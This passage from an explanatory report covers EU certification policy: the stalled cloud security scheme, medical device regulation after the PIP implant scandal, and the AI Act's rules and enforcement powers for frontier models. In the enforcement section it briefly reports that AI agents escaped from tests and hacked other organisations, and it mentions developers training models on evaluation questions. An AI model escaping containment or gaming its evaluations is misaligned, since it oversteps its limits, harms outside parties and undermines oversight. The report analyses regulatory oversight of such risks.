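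France had a point about the risk, and nobody has found a purely technical answer to it. But the opponents seem to have been right about procedure, because it is hard to read the 2019 Act as showing that legislators decided to exclude providers because of where their owners live.

The drafts shifted between the two positions. A spring 2022 draft required providers at the high level to have their headquarters in the EU, keep and process data there, and be free of control from outside the EU. A May 2023 draft limited these rules to a top tier within the high level, meant for especially sensitive data. An American company could have taken part in a service at that tier only as a minority partner in a joint venture. By March 2024 the drafts had dropped the immunity requirements and instead required providers to disclose where they stored and processed data and which countries' laws applied to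 them.

The national authorities put off their opinion on the March 2024 draft of the cloud scheme, and the scheme never reached the committee vote. ENISA could have sent the draft to the Commission without their opinion, and the Commission could then have found out whether the committee would approve it, but neither did so. Cullen International, a consultancy that follows digital regulation, noted in its analysis of the Commission's 2026 proposal that a final draft was still pending.

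Population shares help to explain the caution. On current figures, France, Italy and Spain together have about 39% of the EU's population, so with any fourth government they could have blocked a positive opinion on a scheme without immunity rules. The seven governments on the other side have only about a fifth of the population, but with Germany they would have had around 38%, enough to block a positive opinion on a scheme with immunity rules. Each camp could therefore hope to delay the other's text, and Germany was bound to disappoint one of them.

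### Why governments fight over a voluntary text

Governments spent years on a certificate that no provider would have to obtain, possibly because the voluntary stage may be their best chance to influence a compulsory one.

A certification scheme is first adopted as an implementing act, which a few large member states can delay. A delegated act may later make the scheme mandatory, and blocking that act in the Council takes at least 20 governments. The Netherlands and its allies had strong reason to treat a voluntary immunity rule as if it were already binding, because they could not count on finding 20 governments to block a later mandate.

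Governments that want strict rules face the same pressure. A delegated act under NIS2 can require hospitals to use a certified cloud service, but it cannot add conditions missing from the certification scheme. If France had accepted the March 2024 draft and the Commission had later made the certificate compulsory, French hospitals would have had to buy certified services even though the certificate gave no protection from American courts. To change that, France would have had to reopen the scheme and win another committee vote.

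A weak European scheme could also have displaced France's stricter national one straight away, even if the Commission never made certification compulsory. France's cloud certificate, SecNumCloud, does require protection from non-EU law, but under Article 57 an EU scheme replaces national ones for the same services. France could try to keep SecNumCloud for some uses on national security grounds, but it would have to defend each use.

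Governments had also seen the EU propose making voluntary recommendations mandatory. In 2020 the EU agreed the 5G Security Toolbox, which recommends how to treat risky telecoms suppliers. In *The spotlight on suppliers*, Charalambous and Michael (2026) report that by most accounts fewer than half of EU countries acted on the recommendations, and they describe the 2026 proposal as largely the Commission's response to this low uptake. They also question whether it means the toolbox failed, since some governments may simply have judged their own risks differently. Either way, a government that agreed to the toolbox because it was voluntary now faces a proposal to make much of it law.

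Commercial interests would probably have caused a dispute even without the prospect of mandatory certification, because a top-level label that Amazon and Microsoft could not get on their own would have hurt them in public tenders. That prospect raised the stakes for governments on both sides and made the scheme's voluntary status a poor reason to compromise.

### The proposed second Cybersecurity Act

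On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Act. Its memorandum describes the certification framework as stalled and attributes this partly to debates about data sovereignty, the central issue in the cloud dispute.

Under the proposal, ENISA would have to deliver a candidate scheme within 12 months of a detailed request from the Commission. That deadline alone would have changed little, because ENISA drafted both the EUCC and the cloud scheme in roughly that time. The proposal also sets time limits for the ECCG's opinion and for sending the draft to the Commission, the stages at which the cloud scheme stalled. These limits could at least make a disagreement explicit, but they could not guarantee a qualified majority. To fund its wider role, ENISA's budget would average €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, over 80% more than in 2025. Part of this would come from fees, including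 those for keeping schemes up to date.

The proposal would also extend certification from products and services to whole organisations. A scheme for what the Commission calls "cyber posture" would certify how well an organisation manages its security. A company that runs power grids in five countries could then use one certificate to show all five national authorities that it meets its NIS2 duties.

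The Commission considered making this certificate mandatory for essential entities in certain risk scenarios but recommended voluntary certification instead, arguing that it keeps the law proportionate. Even if certification is voluntary at first, the Commission could later require whole categories of entities to obtain such a certificate if Article 24 of NIS2 stays as it is.

The largest change is in the treatment of non-technical risk, the danger that a foreign state will use its influence over a supplier. Cullen International explains that certification schemes would deal with technical risks only. Non-technical risk would move to a separate part of the law with its own procedure, as follows:

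1. The Commission or at least three member states ask for an EU-wide risk assessment of a particular supply chain, normally to be finished within six months.
2. The Commission may designate a non-EU country as a source of serious and structural risk to ICT supply chains.
3. The Commission identifies the key ICT assets in the sectors concerned and draws up lists of high-risk suppliers, based on where companies are established and who owns or controls them.
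4. It can then forbid essential and important entities to use those suppliers' components in the key assets, or make them remove components already in place.

This answers the procedural objection to the old cloud drafts, because legislators would decide openly whether a supplier's nationality should count. But it doesn't give France what it wanted, because a disclosure order from an American court would matter only if the Commission were willing to treat the United States or an American provider as a serious risk. That is a much bigger step than writing an immunity rule into a cloud certificate.

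Geopolitics would also play some part in certification. Charalambous and Michael point out that high-risk suppliers could not get European certificates. Their products might pass every test and still not qualify. If certification then became compulsory for those products, the suppliers would be shut out of that market without a separate sales ban.

Critics have focused on how much discretion this leaves. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, told the Commission in April that the idea of non-technical risk was highly subjective and arbitrary. China has an obvious interest, since Huawei and other Chinese suppliers were widely seen as the main targets. But some Europeans have similar concerns. In *Securing Europe Without Sacrificing Regulatory Certainty*, De Lara accepts that foreign interference is a real danger but argues that vague thresholds could deter investment in power grids and networks,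 because buyers cannot tell whether today's equipment will be lawful in ten years. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, supports the supply-chain framework in principle but asks for a clearer and more predictable procedure.

The Commission estimates that removing high-risk equipment could cost mobile operators between €3.4 billion and €4.3 billion a year over five years, which is enough to make governments cautious. It expects simpler compliance to save businesses up to €15.3 billion over the same period, but those savings would not necessarily go to the operators that have to replace equipment.

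Negotiations in the Council suggest that governments fight mainly about binding consequences. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that delegations generally welcomed the voluntary nature of certification and the attempt to speed it up, but wanted a bigger role for member states in writing schemes and questioned some deadlines. The supply-chain rules met with more resistance. Governments asked how the Commission would pick key assets and high-risk suppliers, and several entered formal reservations, including on the use of implementing acts. Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether Article 114, the internal market provision, is the right legal basis for the proposal.

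In late November the governments removed the power to designate whole countries. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek business newspaper report that draws on Politico, this followed an 11-month dispute with Beijing, which had threatened countermeasures. The Netherlands had warned the EU in written comments to consider possible retaliation. The EU-level assessments for each sector would now include risks from non-EU countries. TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* adds that the EU could still ban or remove dangerous equipment but would target individual companies.

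The Commission's draft tied high-risk status to a supplier's links with a designated country. Without designated countries, legislators need another way to decide which suppliers to bar from holding a certificate. They could name companies one by one, which would probably lead to more lawsuits, or let all suppliers apply and rely on the separate bans.

The change also comes only from the Council. Parliament has to agree to the final text, and Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, has already criticised the decision, arguing that the EU loses influence if it will not name its adversaries. The proposal is one of the priorities in the EU institutions' joint economic roadmap, and the Council of the EU's *Steady progress on the 'One Europe, One Market' Roadmap* (2026) reports that in October the institutions reaffirmed that they would deliver the roadmap's measures on time. But by early December the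 Council did not appear to have settled its overall negotiating position. Until the two institutions agree on a new law, the 2019 Act remains in force, with its voluntary certificates and its duty to consider making them compulsory.

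## Medical devices in the EU

Two EU regulations of 2017 ended self-assessment for whole classes of medical devices and diagnostic tests and required their makers to use notified bodies instead. EU governments still dispute whether to take the same step for cloud services. Legislators have since postponed the deadlines for devices and tests repeatedly, and makers can still sell many older products under the previous rules until 2027 or later. Yet the best-known scandal behind the reform involved a product that a notified body had been checking for years.

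### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved implants made with medical-grade silicone, but for several years PIP used industrial silicone instead. The French authorities discovered this in 2010, after thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

PIP had chosen a procedure called full quality assurance, in which the notified body examines the design file and audits the maker's quality system but does not routinely test the finished implants. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the company's business records or had any implants examined.

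Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected the claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

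The Court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to stay alert, and to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. This rule is sensible for honest mistakes but weak against fraud, because a maker that knows when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence that would oblige them to look further.

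The Court held that the notified body's role is to protect patients, but that national law decides whether patients can sue it for compensation if it fails in that role. National courts had already disagreed on this. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims.

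Breast implants had been in the highest risk class since 2003, so PIP could not lawfully have sold them without a notified body. The case is therefore poor evidence for moving products out of self-assessment, and much better evidence for supervising notified bodies more strictly. The 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years, and every existing body had to apply for designation again under tighter rules.

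Other failures from the same period had different causes. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) also discusses metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes, and concludes that makers had collected too little clinical data for some devices. The new regulations therefore require more clinical evidence as well as more outside assessment.

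### Which products lost self-assessment

EU law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most class I devices, such as sticking plasters, assess their own products, while any device in a higher class needs a notified body. Legislators can therefore end self-assessment for thousands of products by changing a classification rule.

Under the old directive, many medical apps were in class I. Rule 11 of the devices regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes also starts in class IIa, and all other software is in class I. A developer whose app assesses photographs of moles for signs of cancer would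 now need a notified body, even if the app had been on sale for years. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Rule 11 has moved most medical software into the higher classes, including most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions.

The change was even larger for diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation. The old directive listed the few kinds of test that needed a notified body, such as HIV tests, and let makers assess nearly all the others. The new regulation sorts every test into one of four risk classes and allows self-assessment mainly in the lowest. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the share of tests needing a notified body would rise from about 8% to about 80%.

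Neither regulation permanently exempted products already on the market. Notified bodies therefore had to assess new products and reassess old ones at the same time, under stricter requirements than before.

### Five postponements

The devices regulation was due to apply from May 2020 and the diagnostics regulation from May 2022. Products with certificates under the old directives had until May 2024 at the latest. The EU changed these dates five times:

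| Published | What it postponed | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Notified body assessment for existing class I devices that had moved to a higher class | May 2020 | May 2024 |
| April 2020 | Start of the devices regulation | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Full compliance for existing diagnostic tests | May 2022 for most, May 2024 for those with certificates | May 2025 to May 2027, highest risk first |
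| March 2023 | Full compliance for existing devices | May 2024 | December 2027 for high-risk devices, December 2028 for the rest |
| July 2024 | Full compliance for existing diagnostic tests | May 2025 to May 2027 | December 2027 to December 2029, highest risk first |

The pandemic caused the one-year delay in April 2020 and contributed to later ones, but the extensions of 2023 and 2024 came mainly from fear of shortages. In November 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were set to expire. By October that year, notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 under the new rules. If legislators had kept the 2024 deadline, hospitals could have lost access to products that nobody suspected of being unsafe.

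The deadline for software that Rule 11 moved out of class I was postponed from May 2020 to December 2028. An app already on sale before the new rules applied can therefore stay on the market for more than seven years without the outside assessment that legislators thought it needed, as long as its maker meets certain conditions and does not change it significantly.

### Notified bodies and certificates

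According to the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, the number of bodies designated under the devices regulation rose from 18 in 2020 to 25 in 2021, the year the regulation began to apply, and then to 36 in 2022, 42 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 52. The Commission's evaluation found that capacity for devices had returned to roughly its level under the old directives, but that it was too early to say the same for diagnostics. Only 10 bodies could certify diagnostic tests in spring 2023, nearly a year after the diagnostics regulation began to apply, and 19 could by February 2026.

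The most complete figures on their work come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey of all notified bodies that the Commission paid for. These are its running totals:

| Date | Device applications | Device certificates | Diagnostic test applications | Diagnostic test certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
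| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 | 345 | 11 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 822 | 268 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 1,634 | 798 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 2,395 | 1,490 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 3,418 | 2,318 |

In February 2026, device applications exceeded certificates by nearly 15,000. This gap does not measure the backlog, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as files that makers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates. The certificate total also overstates how many products have moved to the new rules, since only about half of the device certificates were first-time ones.

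Most notified bodies reported that certification typically takes more than a year from signing the contract. For a certificate covering only the maker's quality system, 62% reported a typical time of 13 to 18 months, and 30% reported 6 to 12 months. Where the notified body also had to certify the product itself, 51% reported 13 to 18 months and 41% reported longer. These are shares of notified bodies rather than of certificates, so a small body counts as much as a large one. Reaching a signed contract took more than two months in about a third of cases.

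Makers cause a good deal of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for devices said more than half of the files they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an earlier round, reports that the file is with the maker for 58% of the process and with the notified body for 42%. Lack of resources accounted for only about 6% of the reasons notified bodies gave for refusing device applications, although an overstretched body can accept an application and process it slowly.

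By 2025 the shortage of assessors had eased. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that notified bodies had cut staff because they had less work. The system may have caught up, or manufacturers with a 2028 deadline may see no reason to hurry. If manufacturers are waiting, notified bodies will need those staff again before the deadline.

### The Commission's proposed reform

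On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. The proposal would put some software, reusable surgical instruments and certain accessories to implants into lower risk classes. Products that drop to class I would generally no longer need a notified body, which would partly reverse Rule 11's effect on software.

Notified bodies would be less involved with the products that still need them. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that continuing risk-based reviews would replace the fixed five-year certificate. Notified bodies would carry out routine audits once every two years and could regularly do so remotely. Manufacturers could also rely on a wider range of evidence, including published studies and computer simulations. Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes separate draft rules on notified bodies' timelines, quotations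 and fee transparency.

Remote audits are hard to defend after the PIP breast implant scandal, because an auditor on a video call sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show. They are easier to defend for a software company, whose records are already digital, than for an implant factory.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants notified bodies to make more use of earlier assessments, including those from other countries, and wants to exempt some product updates from full reassessment. It would halve assessment fees for small firms that make devices for children or for rare conditions. It also wants to remove overlaps with the AI Act for medical devices that use AI. The full Parliament is due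 to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned on the day of the committee vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members, which include TÜV Rheinland, earn money from those checks. But the industry groups that want fewer checks have an equally direct interest in the outcome.

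### Has safety improved?

The Commission notes in its evaluation that no major safety crisis has occurred since the regulations came in, but this is weak evidence that they work. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP over a ten-year period without uncovering the fraud, and the devices regulation had applied for less than five years when the Commission published its evaluation. Because of the extensions, many devices on sale during those years had also never gone through the new assessment.

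Figures on incidents would be more useful, but the EU had no consolidated statistics on device safety under the old directives, and national authorities recorded and investigated problems in different ways. If reported incidents rose or fell now, officials could not tell whether safety or reporting had changed. The new European database of devices was supposed to help, but it is years late, and its module for incident reports was not ready when the first four modules became compulsory in May 2026.

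The new rules may still be better for patients, because makers have to produce more clinical evidence and notified bodies work under closer supervision. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) counts both as benefits. Such requirements probably prevent some harm, though nobody has measured how much.

The evidence of delay is stronger and more precise than the evidence on costs and lost products, because notified bodies can count applications and months. The Commission's summary calls compliance costs disproportionate, especially for small firms and makers of niche devices, and finds that fewer devices are available. It also acknowledges limits in the data and in any monetary comparison of costs and benefits. In an October 2024 resolution, Parliament complained of shortages.

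Counting the products withdrawn from sale would not show how much harm the regulations did. Makers also drop products because sales are poor or a better version exists, and comparable figures from before 2017 are scarce. Some withdrawals may even be a success, if the maker could not show that the product worked. Under the old directives, European patients often got new devices years before American patients did, sometimes on too little evidence. The Commission concluded that it could not determine what would have happened without the regulations, so nobody can say with confidence whether patients have gained or lost overall.

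### Assessors and standards came too late

Most of the delay was avoidable, because legislators set a date for the requirement to take effect without making sure that anyone could carry out the assessments by then. They chose May 2020, later postponed it to May 2021, and left notified bodies to obtain their new designations in the meantime.

Standards were late as well. The Commission listed the first harmonised standards for the devices regulation in July 2021, two months after manufacturers had to comply with it. By October 2025 it had listed 38 for the two regulations together. Without a listed standard, each notified body has to judge for itself whether a device meets a general requirement, and manufacturers complained that different bodies reached different answers. The authorities issued more than 100 guidance documents to make up for the missing standards, but only about 40% of respondents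 to the Commission's consultation thought these made the law clearer.

The Cyber Resilience Act avoids part of this problem by allowing a certificate to be compulsory only if a usable certification scheme exists. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, for which standards were late too.

If legislators wait until assessors are ready, makers may do nothing until a deadline is close. The later extensions dealt with this by setting an earlier deadline for applying. Makers of existing devices got the extra time only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024, and device applications rose by 5,563 between February and June that year, more than between any other two surveys. Applications for diagnostic tests also rose fastest around their first such deadline, in May 2025. Legislators could have done the same in 2017 by making the application deadline depend on having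 enough notified bodies and standards, and setting the certificate deadline a couple of years later.

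## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models

The AI Act of 2024 had the same problem as the medical device rules. Legislators set dates for assessing high-risk AI systems before the necessary standards existed, and in July 2026 they postponed those dates by at least a year. The delay does not affect the most capable models, because the Act has separate rules for them. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but they do not need a certificate or approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer and require the developer to withdraw it. It cannot require an independent body to assess every such model before release, and changing that would probably take a new law.

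### High-risk systems and their new dates

The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. A program that ranks job applicants is a system, while the language model it runs on may also power chatbots and coding tools. Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, according to its definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

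A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under EU law, or is such a product itself. The provider, usually the developer, must show before sale that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 of the original Act, available in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), determines who checks this:

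| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment | The provider | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | August 2027 | August 2028 |

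Most listed systems need only self-assessment. A company that makes recruitment software checks its own quality system and technical documents, declares that the software complies and adds the CE mark. Makers of biometric systems can avoid a notified body only if there are standards or common specifications for them to follow.

The new dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up the responsible authorities. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting the rules once standards and other aids were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have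 to postpone the rules once more or let them start without the standards.

To prevent a shortage of assessors, the regulation also lets notified bodies that already assess other products, such as medical devices, assess the AI in them for now, under certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling that type of system without an assessment until it significantly changes the design.

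### Duties without a certificate

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, but may argue that its model is an exception.

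The Commission can also put a model in the category on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act.

All providers of general-purpose models have to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to:

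- evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

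The article doesn't set a pass mark or require an outside assessor. The developer doesn't sign a declaration of conformity, and the model doesn't get a CE mark.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice or a harmonised standard, though only the standard would bring a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

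### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with the AI Office organising the work. The Commission published it in July 2025 and judged it adequate on 1 August. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing one, a signatory has to:

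1. Write a safety framework that includes its criteria for an acceptable level of risk.
2. Identify the systemic risks. It must always consider four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk using tests of the model and other evidence, and compare the result with its criteria.
4. Add safeguards and repeat the analysis if a risk is unacceptable.
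5. Describe the results and the reasons for release in a report for the AI Office.

A signatory promises not to release the model until it has found the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself and decides whether it has met them. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval. The Office should get the report by the time of release, though in some cases a company may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore read the main safety evidence after the public has started using the model.

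The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. Signatories may skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

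A new model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors should not qualify for the first exception, so the code calls for outside testing where it matters most. But the company itself decides whether the model qualifies. The second exception is understandable while good evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of evaluators does not delay releases. Even when neither exception applies, the evaluators issue no certificate, and the company may release the model over their objections if it still judges the risk acceptable.

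Signing the code mainly makes compliance easier to show. The Commission checks whether a signatory follows the code, while a company that has not signed must explain how its own methods satisfy the Act and can expect more questions. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. But the European Parliament and Council note in the 2026 regulation that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so a signatory that keeps all its commitments can still breach Article 55.

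### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Its main powers have applied since 2 August 2026:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | The information it has is not enough to judge compliance, or it is investigating systemic risk |
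| 93 | Request risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can also fine a provider for refusing access to its model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

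The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets the detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand access not only to the interface that customers use, but also to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that can see the test questions could train the model to do well on them.

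The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had any contracts in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best-qualified testers, since companies that evaluate frontier models usually work under contract to the developers. Experts must also protect confidential information, and the provider may object to an appointment. The Commission can recruit through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should save time in an emergency.

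Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation comes closest to a power to stop a release. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

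A provider could challenge this power in court. An implementing act cannot add to the law it implements, and the regulation cites two articles that let the Commission arrange evaluations and proceedings for fines, neither of which mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only sets out how to do this quickly. Neither side could safely assume that the Court would agree with it.

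Even if the power survives a challenge, the Commission has to use it case by case. It must find out about a dangerous model, suspect an infringement and act before the release. If nobody intervenes, the developer may release the model, whereas a compulsory assessment would make the developer wait until the assessment was complete.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission began with written requests for information. It had sent over 30 by early October, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*, in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, reported that the Commission sent questions about safety precautions to all the large developers, including Google.

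In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to expect that question, because over the summer their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

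On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026) adds that each company had received two requests, that the replies arrived on 24 November, and that the Commission had imposed no penalties.

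Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of fines proves little. Access to models is more worrying. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to hand over its weights, but a fine will not help much if American law forbids the company to comply.

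The AI Office is also small for the job. It had about 125 staff in October. Before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández put the total at 140 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, with 40 working on AI safety. Those 40 people could probably examine a few models closely each year, but not every update from every large developer.

### Routes to a compulsory assessment

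Until July 2026, the code of practice seemed the most obvious route to mandatory outside evaluation. The old Article 56(6), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". One could read this as a power to bind every developer, including Meta, to the code's rules on outside evaluators.

That reading was always doubtful, because the EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for codes of conduct that companies are free to ignore. The European Parliament and Council settled the matter by deleting the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act, with effect from 27 July 2026. They reasoned that codes with so little legal effect do not need such approval. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the Act's duties, monitors how well it works and publishes its view.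 It must take utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, where member states sit, but can no longer seek a binding committee vote.

The remaining option is Article 56(9), which lets the Commission adopt common rules for how model providers carry out their duties, through an implementing act under the examination procedure. Unlike the code, these rules would bind companies that did not sign it. Because the code was ready by the deadline of 2 August 2025, the Commission may now use this power only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. That could still happen, since the Commission has to keep monitoring the code and could cite the summer's escapes as evidence that it does not work.

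It is less clear how much common rules could require. Article 55 tells providers to evaluate their models, and a rule that outsiders must take part in the tests could count as a detail of how to do so. A rule that nobody may release a model without an outsider's certificate would go much further. Legislators specified in Article 43 when a system needs a notified body but wrote nothing similar for models, so a court would probably conclude that they had not left the decision to require certification to an implementing act. Common rules could therefore make independent testing compulsory at most, but not certification.

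The Commission would also face a political problem, because it would have to declare a code inadequate after most leading developers had signed it. That would give them little reason to sign another.

Article 41 is a milder version of the same idea. If standards bodies refuse or fail to deliver a standard the Commission requested, the Commission can write common specifications itself, including for the duties of model providers. A company that departs from them must justify its own method as at least equivalent. The specifications could give evaluations a common method and perhaps a pass mark, both of which a compulsory assessment would need, but companies would still assess their own models.

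The Commission can use delegated acts under Article 43(6) to make third-party assessment compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. It could move listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from self-assessment to assessment by notified bodies. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Such an act would be hard for governments to stop, because the Council can object only if 20 states agree.

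But an assessor of recruitment software would check whether it treats applicants fairly and accurately, not whether the underlying model can help someone make a biological weapon. The 2026 regulation requires model suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that makers of high-risk systems need, so the assessor might learn something about the model, but this would fall far short of assessing it.

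Another delegated power, in Article 51(3), lets the Commission change the thresholds for systemic risk. The Commission can use it to bring more models under Article 55, but not to add to the duties in that article.

To require a certificate before release, legislators would almost certainly have to amend the Act. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, but it mostly postponed or lightened obligations, and the original August 2026 deadline gave everyone a reason to hurry. A compulsory certificate would add an obligation, with no such deadline to speed it up. It would also mainly affect American companies, and Bloomberg notes that even the planned investigations could raise tensions with Washington.

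### The Commission as an assessor of systems

The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission one role in assessing AI systems before they go on the market. Under the new Article 75(1e), its AI Office is responsible for the third-party assessment of certain high-risk systems. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. If a notified body does the job badly, the Commission can withdraw the task at once.

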